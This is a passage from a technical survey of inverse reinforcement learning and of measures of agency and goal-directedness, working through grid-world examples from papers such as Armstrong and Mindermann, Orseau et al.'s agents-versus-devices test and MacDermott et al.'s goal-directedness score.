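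The likelihood has its own bias, though. It makes the ten steps about six times more probable under −1, −1 and 1 than under 0, 0 and 1, because larger differences between cells make a softmax agent more consistent. The prior has to counter this bias. *[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)* (2024) lists the priors that Ramachandran and Amir suggested: a uniform one for an observer with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian one for worlds where most cells have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior for worlds with a few highly rewarded goals. A Laplacian prior makes a reward's probability fall exponentially with its absolute size. With a scale of 0.5, it turns the six-to-one odds for −1, −1 and 1 into odds of about nine to one for 0, 0 and 1. Its logarithm amounts to Ng and Russell's penalty, and someone still has to choose its strength.

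No amount of data can separate a reward from its shaped version, since the two have the same likelihood. The Bayesian observer can quantify its uncertainty, whereas the linear programme returns a single answer. But the Bayesian observer needs more computation, because it has to solve the planning problem again for each reward it considers.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues took a different approach in 2008 with maximum-entropy IRL, which assigns probabilities to whole paths. The observer counts features along each path, such as the number of steps or of turns, and looks for a distribution over paths whose average counts match the observed ones. Many distributions do. The method picks the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match, and in a grid without random slips this has the form

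P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) holds the feature counts, θ their weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and better paths are exponentially more so.

Fitting θ is simple in principle. Suppose there are only two routes to a goal, of 10 and 12 steps, and people take the short one 88% of the time, for an average of 10.24 steps. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the model predicts that they take the short route only 73% of the time, for an average of 10.54 steps. This average is too high, so the penalty must rise, and at about 1 the two averages match. The gradient of the likelihood is exactly this difference between observed and expected counts. A weight of zero can't match the observed average, so this method also rules out the degenerate answer. As Fischer describes, Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 3,000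 hours of driving on a road network with 300,000 states, where it predicted drivers' routes better than a maximum-margin method related to Ng and Russell's.

### An agent that might be bad at getting what it wants

All of these methods assume that the agent seeks reward and more or less knows how to get it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the agent's policy perfectly and has to infer both p and R from it.

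In the row of three cells, an agent that maximises the rewards 0, 0 and 1 always steps right. So does an agent that minimises the rewards 0, 0 and −1, which goes to cell 3 and stays there because the reward is lowest. In general, if planner p with reward R produces the observed policy, so does the reversed planner −p with reward −R. Some degenerate pairs also fit the policy without explaining it. One has a planner that ignores the reward and always steps right. Another combines a planner that looks only one move ahead with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each cell. With a suitable planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

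Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse agent. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to that program. The degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair generates the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself, and a few lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair.

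For people, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased people are and when. For instance, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They do prove their results about the reversed and degenerate pairs, for programming languages in which operations like negation are short.

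The conjecture does not apply in a grid where the experimenter wrote the planner, because value iteration and four object rewards make a very short program. But the proofs still hold. The simple pair and its reversal are about equally complex, and a degenerate pair can reuse the simple pair's short code to generate the policy.

An observer who only wants to predict the agent's moves can use any of the compatible pairs, because they all give the same predictions. A machine meant to help the agent needs to know which pair is right, because it should open the way to cell 3 under one pair and block it under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

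### Watching the agent somewhere else

One natural response is to watch the agent in more than one environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh develop this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They call differences such as scale representational and treat them as superficial. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental because it comes from watching the agent in too few environments. If the observer can design any environment, it can determine a reward over d states to within ε, and the number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε).

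A logarithm is plausible because a good experiment can halve the range of possible answers. For example, suppose an optimal agent has a known step cost of 0.01 and no discounting, and its reward for orange exceeds its reward for green by between 0 and 0.5. An experimenter puts orange 25 steps further away than green. If the agent still goes to orange, the difference in reward is at least 0.25, and if not, it is at most 0.25. Five well-chosen distances narrow the range to about 0.016. Amin and Singh also gave a simpler algorithm that picks each new environment to shrink the set of possible rewards, and in a small maze it did much better than inference from a single environment.

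Changing the agent's discount factor can also work, an approach associated with *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). The shaped reward in the table above produces the same behaviour as the original at γ = 0.9, but the gain of 9 and the loss of 10 cancel only at that value. At γ = 0.5, an agent with the original reward still stays in cell 3. An agent with the shaped reward shuttles between cells 3 and 2, because that gives a total of about 6.7, compared with 2 for staying. An experimenter can rarely change an agent's discount factor directly, but raising the chance that an episode ends after each move has much the same effect.

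Changing the walls can also expose a shaped reward if the reward depends on the action chosen rather than the resulting move. Suppose the shaped reward is 10 for stepping left from cell 3 and 1 for stepping right, and the experimenter then walls the agent into cell 3. An agent with the original reward gets 1 whatever it does, so it has no preference. An agent with the shaped reward pushes left against the new wall forever. If the reward instead depends on where the agent ends up, the shaping never changes what the agent does at that discount factor, so no wall can expose it.

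These experiments work well against the ambiguity they were designed to address, but they can't rule out the reversed planner, which makes the same moves as the original in every maze and at every discount factor. Ruling it out requires an assumption about the agent that the observations can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

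The weakest assumption of this kind in a grid is that β is positive, meaning that the agent tends to move towards what it likes. Every observer in the maze experiments made this assumption. It rules out the perverse agent but leaves open how the agent falls short of optimal behaviour. Researchers have built particular failings, such as short-sighted planning, into the planner and inferred them together with the preferences. This helps if the agent's actual failing is one they modelled.

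### When the assumed planner is wrong

A wrong assumption does more harm than a vague one, because the observer becomes more confident in the wrong answer as it sees more choices. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is ten steps from orange, which is worth 1 to it, and two steps from green, which is worth 0.5. After discounting, orange is worth 0.35 and green about 0.41, so the agent goes to green. An observer who believes that the discount factor is 0.99 concludes that green must be worth at least 92% as much as orange, and seeing the same choice a hundred more times makes it surer of this. Random errors would average out, but the agent's impatience biases every choice in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise the softmax model of people for the same reason, since people's errors are systematic.

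If the trouble comes from assuming a planner, the observer could instead learn how the agent behaves. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) does this for goal recognition. In its example, a person leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or an office to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally short, but she always takes the one that goes north first, past a park. When she sets off due east, an observer who assumes only that she takes a shortest path can't tell which place she is going to, but an observer who has seen her earlier walks will infer that she is going to the office.

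GRAIL learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from recorded demonstrations. Given the beginning of a new path, it compares the observed actions with those each policy would have produced and picks the goal with the smallest mean squared difference. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated action in each state. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and AIRL does something similar but also learns a reward function. They compared GRAIL with a method that learns by trial and error how much an optimal agent would value each action for each goal, then compares the path with those values.

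Their grid has 9 × 9 cells including the border, with one obstacle and up to six goals. In a test modelled on the walk past the park, all three versions named the right goal every time from the first 20% to 40% of the path, while the rival did no better than chance. In another test, the agent made pointless turns on the spot before every action. The table gives F1 scores with six goals, where 1 is perfect:

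| Agent | Path seen | Rival | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Pointless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest paths | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest paths | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Learning from demonstrations clearly helps when the agent has odd habits. When the agent has no such habits, cloning does worse than assuming optimality, and the small leads of the other two versions at 30% are well within the variation between runs. The habits were also easier to learn than a real pedestrian's would be, because Elhadad and colleagues wrote them by hand and used the same rule to make all ten paths per goal, seven for training and three for testing.

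GRAIL avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by never separating the reward from the planner. It can do this because each demonstration is labelled with its goal, so someone must have known what the agent wanted in those cases. This approach is at a disadvantage when the goals or the grid change. An observer with a planner can handle a new maze, but Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL only on the goals and grid it was trained on, and they list both as limitations.

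### Tasks with stages

A single reward for each cell can't describe every task. A warehouse robot that fetches parcels from one corner and delivers them to another will cross the same cell in opposite directions, so its moves will seem contradictory to an observer who tries to explain them with one reward per cell.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine for such tasks, which is a small diagram of a task's stages with rules for which kinds of cell move the agent from one stage to the next. Their observer knows how the grid works and how probable each action is in a cell after each possible history of cells. It doesn't see the rewards or the stages, or know which cells are special.

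The inference compares pairs of histories that bring the robot to the same cell. If its action probabilities there differ, the two histories must have left it at different stages. Each such pair rules out some candidate machines. A logic solver then finds every combination of stages and cell labels that remains.

The experiments used a 4 × 4 grid where the robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell. In one task it had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells, and in the other it had to patrol four rooms in order. With histories of up to nine cells, the solver found 12 solutions for the first task and 36 for the second. Every solution was the correct machine except for the names of its parts.

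Shehab and colleagues also proved that histories never need to be longer than the number of cells times the square of the largest number of stages allowed. For 16 cells and four stages this limit is 256, far more than the nine that sufficed. Even histories of length nine produced 414 million informative pairs in the patrol task, which took up about 25 gigabytes. They therefore wrote a version that looks for pairs that split the surviving candidates most evenly, so that each answer can eliminate about half of them. It needed about 0.3 million pairs and half the time. Choosing pairs at random left hundreds of candidates at the same depth.

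They recover only the structure of the task. Earlier work covers the separate step of finding the rewards attached to it. They also assume that the observer knows the robot's action probabilities exactly and that the robot is optimal apart from a controlled amount of randomness. If the observer had to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trajectories, two histories could seem to differ by chance, and the observer would then infer a stage that isn't there.

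### What theory of mind adds

Jara-Ettinger argues that theory of mind and IRL make the same inference. If so, their parts should correspond, and Ruiz-Serra and Harré examine the algorithms to see how. Rewards stand for desires, and β stands for how rational the observer takes the agent to be. Beliefs would have to enter through what the agent thinks its actions do and what it can see of the state.

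Most IRL leaves out the agent's beliefs. Ng and Russell's observer uses the true transition probabilities and assumes that the agent uses them too. If an agent walks to the empty left end of a corridor because it thinks the orange object is there, this observer has to conclude that the agent likes the left end. The model in the food-truck study could account for the agent's false belief.

Allowing for beliefs also makes the ambiguity worse, because either a strange belief or a strange taste could now explain the same path. The agent's next moves can help. If it finds nothing at the left end and turns round, it was probably looking for something, and if it stays, it probably wanted to be there. Ruiz-Serra and Harré also describe a simpler model of games by Yoshida and colleagues, in which everyone has the same rewards and knows them, and the observer has to infer only how sophisticated the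 other player's reasoning is.

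## Goal-seeking agent or reactive device: a Bayesian test on paths

The observers in the last two sections all assumed that the agent had a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a test that does not make this assumption. The test compares two explanations of a path, that the system seeks a goal or that it only reacts to what is in front of it, and returns the probability that the system is an agent.

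### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent using the physical stance traces the electricity through the computer's circuits. An opponent using the design stance follows its program and assumes the machine is working properly. An opponent using the intentional stance treats it as a rational player who knows the position and wants to win, works out the best move, and expects the computer to play it. Dennett thought only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess computers, even those of 1971.

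Orseau and colleagues choose between stances by comparing the descriptions each one gives. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics describes the fall better. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo reacts to each position without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A system can therefore count as an agent without planning, as long as it is easier to describe by its goal than by its reactions.

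They call the alternative to an agent a device and connect it with the physical stance. But a rule such as "turn when you meet a wall" describes only how the machine works, not its physics, which is closer to Dennett's design stance. The calculation is the same whichever stance we assign to the device.

### The two likelihoods

The test grid contains walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in a sequence that the experimenter supplies.

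A device chooses its action from two facts: its last action, and the kind of cell that lies ahead in that direction. The cell can be a wall, empty, or one of the four balloons, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A fixed rule assigns one action to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 280 trillion. Orseau and colleagues also allow unreliable devices, which have their own probabilities for the four actions in each context. The observer doesn't know these probabilities and treats all combinations as equally likely beforehand. Averaging over them gives

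P(path | device) = Π over contexts c of [ 3! × n_up! × n_down! × n_left! × n_right! / (n_c + 3)! ]

where n_c is the number of times context c came up and the other n's count the actions taken in it. The formula is easier to follow one move at a time. The probability of an action is the number of times the system has already taken it in this context, plus one, divided by the number of earlier visits to the context, plus four. An action has a probability of 1/4 on the first visit. If the system keeps repeating it, the probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

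For the agent hypothesis, the observer runs a planner for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. This gives the set of best actions in every cell. The agent picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε either, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaging gives

P(path | goal) = Π over best moves of 1/k × Π over other moves of 1/(4 − k) × 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, T⁺) ]

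Here k is the number of best actions in the cell where the agent made the move, T is the number of moves, T⁺ is the number of those moves that were among the best, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. The likelihood under the agent hypothesis is the average of the likelihoods for the four balloons. If the two hypotheses have equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent is this average divided by the sum of the likelihoods under the two hypotheses.

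The agent half of the test is a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but it avoids the trouble softmax observers have with step costs because it has no β or step cost to set. An agent with one goal takes the shortest route at any discount factor between 0 and 1, and the formula depends only on which moves are best, not on how much better they are. However, the formula therefore treats a slightly wasteful move and a disastrous one as equally serious mistakes.

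The two formulas also differ in flexibility, which can decide the result. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves to the right along a corridor to a balloon, all in the same context, and the other balloons lie behind the triangle. The agent likelihood is 1/4 for the choice of balloon times 1/11 for the unknown ε, or 1/44. The device likelihood is 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 1/286. So the test favours the agent by 6.5 to 1, although "keep going right" predicts every move as well as "go to the balloon" does, and a ball rolling down the corridor would get the same result. The device mixture does worse because it spreads probability over all four actions, whereas the agent mixture spreads it only over four goals and an error rate. With 25 moves, the odds would be over 30 to 1.

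### Five orderly paths

Orseau and colleagues report each likelihood as a negative natural logarithm, so lower scores are better. A gap of 2.3 between two scores means one explanation makes the path ten times as probable as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
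| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing goals, if the model allows switching | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if it doesn't | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

Choosing each of the circling path's 25 moves uniformly at random from four options would give a score of 25 ln 4 = 34.7. The agent mixture does worse because circling takes the triangle away from every balloon as often as towards it. The device mixture soon learns the pattern. For a loop of four cells, the formula gives about 18.1, close to the reported 18.0.

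The straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent by about 940 to 1. Its agent score is 11.3, the same as a faultless path of 19 moves would get if ten of those moves offered two equally good directions. The choice of balloon would contribute 1.4, the unknown error rate 3.0, and the ten ties 6.9. Orseau and colleagues point out that the device score is also fairly low, because a path with few turns is easy to describe as a set of reactions.

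The path to the blue balloon shows that the test tolerates many mistakes. The triangle made 66 moves, 30 more than necessary. About 15 of them were mistakes if it was stepping away from the balloon, and up to 30 if it was bumping into walls. The test still favors the agent hypothesis by about 100,000 to 1, because reaching the balloon requires many different actions in places that look alike to a reactive device, and no reactive rule predicts those actions well.

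Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. But a rule for turning at walls predicts its moves very well, and none of the four balloons does. (Their table gives the gap between the two hypotheses as 17.2, although the two scores differ by 25.5. Either figure is decisive.)

In the fifth path, the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then turns and goes to the green one. Baker and colleagues had found that an observer who allows for such changes matches people's judgements best. To allow for them here, Orseau and colleagues borrowed a technique from data compression, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, used to predict streams of binary data. After step t, the observer updates its belief in each goal as follows:

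new weight = t/(t + 1) × current weight + 1/(t + 1) × starting weight

The current weight already takes the latest move into account. In effect, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws one afresh. Allowing switches barely changes the score of an agent that never switches, because the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on multiply to 1/(t + 1), which adds only 3.7 after 40 steps. A switch at step 20 adds about 4.4.

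If the observer assumes that an agent can switch goals, the agent's score for the fifth path improves by 61.8. This changes the odds from about a trillion to one for a device to about 700 trillion to one for an agent. Each switch carries a penalty, because without this penalty an agent that could change its goal at every step would explain almost any path.

Between steps 3 and 19, this observer could tell that the system wasn't heading for the magenta balloon, but not which of the other three was its goal. After the turn, the observer became sure it was the green one only when the system had entered the middle corridor. Deciding that something has a goal can therefore be easier than identifying the goal.

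All these results agree with intuition. That is the only standard available, because the triangle contains neither a planner nor a reactive rule. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the test with human judgements but didn't do so.

### A random walk that counts as a device

In the sixth path, the triangle chose each of its 100 actions uniformly at random from four options. It scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that both scores are high because random behaviour is hard to account for either way. But the posterior depends only on the difference between the scores, and a difference of 2.5 gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

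This path is a random walk in which every action had a probability of 1/4. That description gives a score of 100 ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than both mixtures. (The paper's counts of actions by context add up to 99, presumably because the first action has no predecessor. For 99 actions the score would be 137.2.) The test doesn't include a random walk as a separate hypothesis. If it did, with the same prior as the other two, the posterior would be about 95% for a random walk, 5% for a device and less than 1% for an agent.

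So the 92% isn't evidence that the triangle was reacting to anything. Much of it comes from the four moves made in the context "wall ahead, last action up", when the triangle happened to go right each time. A die would produce those four moves with probability 1/256, but the device formula gives 1/35, because under that formula a device is likely to repeat itself. If the device mixture had given those four moves the same probability as the die, the probability of a device would have been about 62%.

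A random agent like those of Rabinowitz and colleagues is fairer to compare with the device than the die is, because the observer has to learn its action probabilities too. The 99 actions are 20 moves up, 30 down, 22 left and 27 right. Applying the device formula to these totals, as if there were only one context, gives a score of 141.2, slightly better than the 141.6 for the full set of contexts. There is therefore no sign that the triangle's choices depended on what was ahead of it.

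The agent mixture does worst because it can't exactly represent random choice. To choose evenly among the four moves, an agent needs ε = 0.75 in cells with one best move and ε = 0.5 in cells with two. Orseau and colleagues report a best value of about 0.6, which is slightly wrong in both kinds of cell. These errors add up steadily over the walk, while the device mixture gets closer to the true probabilities. A long enough random walk would therefore be classified as a device's with near certainty.

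### How the list of goals decides the result

The four balloons are the only goals an agent can have in this grid. A robot that patrols four rooms in order, like the one in Shehab and colleagues' experiments, might well follow the walls, and the test would classify it as a device because patrolling isn't one of these goals.

Adding goals to the list creates the opposite problem. The general version of the test lets a reward depend on the whole history, so someone could add a fifth goal, "keep circling", that makes each of the 25 circling moves the single best move. The agent score for that path would fall from 37.5 to 4.9, and the odds would become about half a million to one in favour of an agent. To restore the original result, the observer would have to give this goal a prior of less than about one in 2.5 million.

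The fifth goal could also be empty, like the zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning. Every move is equally good under this goal, so the agent chooses each action with probability 1/4. With this goal on the list, the random walk would score about 140.2 as an agent, and the test would give an 80% probability that it is one. The experiments avoid both problems because Orseau and colleagues picked four sensible goals by hand.

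The same difficulty appears in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the standard example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid and remove the cheese. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse wandering at random can't be distinguished from one doing its best to get cheese. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

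Dennett raised a similar objection to his own view. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. From this belief and desire, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. He replies that we already knew this and made up the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance did not improve our prediction.

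A Bayesian observer can apply this reply by giving contrived goals a low prior. In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues give a device a prior of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits in the shortest program for it, and treat goals similarly. But one possible device is a program that takes a goal and plans how to reach it. The device mixture can therefore imitate any agent using only the fixed number of extra bits needed to write this planner, and the evidence for agency can never exceed that number of bits.

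They also suggest penalising devices for computing time, so that any planning a device does counts against it. The agent hypothesis still isn't penalised for planning, however, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a prior such as 2^−2ℓ for goals. They don't derive the factor of two, and it penalises ordinary goals as well as contrived ones. The experiments don't test any of this, because all four balloons have the same prior.

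A later theorem shows why some such penalty is necessary. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), whose first author also worked on the test, proves that for any deterministic system, there is a combination of a goal and an environment it might believe it is in for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof uses a world where any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible, so even a wall-follower would behave optimally in such a world.

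McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for tests like the one from 2018. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, questions whether such tests can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents.

The theorem rules out a test with no prior assumptions about which goals and beliefs are reasonable, but a test with such assumptions is still possible. The theorem shows that an agent description always exists. That description can be as long as a list of everything the system does, though, and a prior that penalises length would exclude it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank descriptions, and they doubt that the one in the proof would often be useful.

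### Agents that are mistaken

In the experiments, the observer assumes that an agent knows the whole grid. If the triangle went straight to an empty corner because it thought the green balloon was there, the test would count its last moves as errors. The same problem would arise with the student in the food-truck study, who walks past one truck to look for another that isn't there. The general formalism allows agents that are uncertain about their environment, so only the experiments have this limit.

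The error model is also crude because, like the softmax observers, it treats mistakes as independent. When a short-sighted planner like those in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model follows a bad plan for many moves, each move counts as a separate error. If the bad plan is easy to describe as a set of reactions, the test may mistake a poor planner for a reactive device. The 66-step path shows that the test can tolerate many errors, but only when no simple reactive rule explains them.

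### Is agency relative to the observer?

Since the result depends on the observer's goals and priors, it is natural to ask whether there is any fact for the test to discover. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first adopting a reference frame, by which they mean four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
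- a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones
- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting

Abel and colleagues support each point with a case where two reasonable choices give different answers. If a learning algorithm uses a neural network to process its observations, the agent could include the random number generator and all the layers of the network, or only the last few layers. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of doing so. A policy that maps each situation to a fixed action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the mapping itself must change. They describe their argument as philosophical and say that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

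Orseau and colleagues accept part of this from the start. They say that whether something is an agent is "observer-relative", because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can use each stance. Their test assumes a boundary, and its list of goals and its priors are its principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. They differ from Abel and colleagues mainly in that they write down much of their frame, so anyone who adopts it will compute the same answer.

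Dennett said in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. In *True Believers* (1981), he wanted to discourage the reading that this makes belief subjective. He wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

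The numbers in the grid support a position between these views. Suppose an observer starts out believing that only one system in a billion is an agent. The straight path to the magenta balloon, with odds of 940 to 1, wouldn't convince this observer that the system is an agent. The path with a change of goal would, as long as the observer considered it possible for agents to switch goals. So strong evidence can bring observers with very different priors to agree, but not if they disagree about which hypotheses to consider, such as whether agents may change their goals.

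Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They also think behaviour alone is an inadequate guide, since systems with very different mechanisms can behave alike. They propose a condition on the mechanism: a system's own activity must change how the system transforms its inputs. A simple reflex fails this condition, and so does a system that has a memory but processes it by fixed rules.

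Kagan and colleagues' condition classifies some systems differently from the balloon test. A program that computes the best route to every balloon once and then looks up each move in a table would fail the condition, as the wall-follower would, but the balloon test would count its path as strong evidence of an agent. Orseau and colleagues would accept this program as an agent, just as they accept AlphaGo's reactive network as a player that wants to win. Kagan and colleagues' condition also requires access to the mechanism, which an observer who has only a path doesn't have.

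*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also looks inside the system, but its test is closer to what Dennett had in mind. The test is whether the system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs about hidden parts of the world, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. It doesn't compare how well two stances predict behaviour. A path through a grid isn't enough for this test either, because two systems with different internal states can take the same path.

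## Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

The balloon test weighs an agent against a reactive device, and its answer depends on which goals and devices the observer has allowed for. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, chose a simpler rival, a system that picks every action uniformly at random. Their score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is the amount by which an observer predicts a system better by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. (A utility function does the same job here as a reward function.)

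### A mouse and some cheese

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is to its left half the time and to its right the other half. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and goes left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The observer models the mouse with a softmax rule like the one in the maze experiments:

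P(towards cheese) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

It then picks the β that best predicts the mouse's choices. Here β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it would be ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
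|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never | −∞ | 0.69 |

Scores add up over decisions, so ten trials with the 80% mouse would typically favour a cheese-seeker over a coin-tosser by about 7 to 1, and ten with the mouse that never misses would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

For a policy π and a utility function U, the general definition is

score(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln P_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

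The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions, and E is an average over the paths that π produces. P_β is a soft-optimal policy, the most random policy that earns a given average utility. (Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same principle.) Each β corresponds to a different average utility, so trying every β covers agents at every level of skill.

Fitting β also makes the score independent of the units of utility. If the observer fixed β at 1, the 80% mouse would score 0.17. Doubling both utilities, to 2 and −2, would lower the same mouse's score to −0.13, which is worse than a coin toss. When the observer fits β, doubling the utilities halves the best β, and the score stays at 0.19. The maze observers couldn't separate β from the scale of the costs, but this score doesn't require separating β from the scale of the utilities.

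In the bottom rows of the table, a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. This is because β can be negative, which describes an agent that prefers worse outcomes. Both mice are clearly responding to the cheese, and neither is likely to behave that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying the score by −1 for any policy that does worse than chance would separate the two. The score measures how strongly behaviour depends on an outcome and does not measure whether the agent likes that outcome, so Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner is not a problem for it.

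### Computing the score in a grid

In a larger grid, an action also matters for what the agent can do later, so the observer has to plan. MacDermott and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Start with a guess for β.
2. Work out the soft-optimal policy for that β.
3. Compare the average utility the agent earns with the average the soft-optimal policy earns.
4. Raise β in proportion to the difference if the agent earns more, and lower it if the agent earns less.
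5. Repeat from step 2 until the averages match, then compute the score.

The 80% mouse's average utility is 0.6. At β = 0, the model's average is 0, so with a step size of 1, β rises by 0.6. The model's average is then 0.54, so β rises by another 0.06, and it keeps rising towards 0.69.

Step 2 uses soft value iteration, which sets each cell's value to (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the value of an action and the sum covers all the actions. Ordinary value iteration uses the value of the best action instead. The soft version gives extra value to cells with several good actions.

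When the observer doesn't know what the agent wants, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to assign a utility to each state, and adjusted its weights together with β. This search can get stuck on a function that isn't the best, so its result is a lower bound on the score.

### The cliff and the wind

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square gives −10, and every other square gives −1. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one extra square up.

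The first experiment took an agent that follows the best policy and replaced some of its actions with random ones.

| Probability of a random action | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should, but the score for the true reward is surprisingly low even at 0.1. In the second experiment, an optimal agent with a single goal square scored 37.8. If the agent has four actions to choose from, making a tenth of its choices random should reduce the maximum score by only about a quarter.

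The likely reason is that the model's assumption about mistakes is wrong for these agents. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes a mistake that loses much reward, whereas these agents were as likely to slip towards the cliff as in any other direction. A few falls lower the average reward so much that only a small β can match it, and with a small β the model barely predicts the agents' actions. The neural network could find a utility function that penalised the same slips less. Orseau and colleagues' agent hypothesis, which treats all mistakes alike, would have suited these agents better. So a low score for a known goal can mean that the agent's mistakes don't fit the model.

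In the second experiment, the agent was always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four, running along the top row and the back column.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

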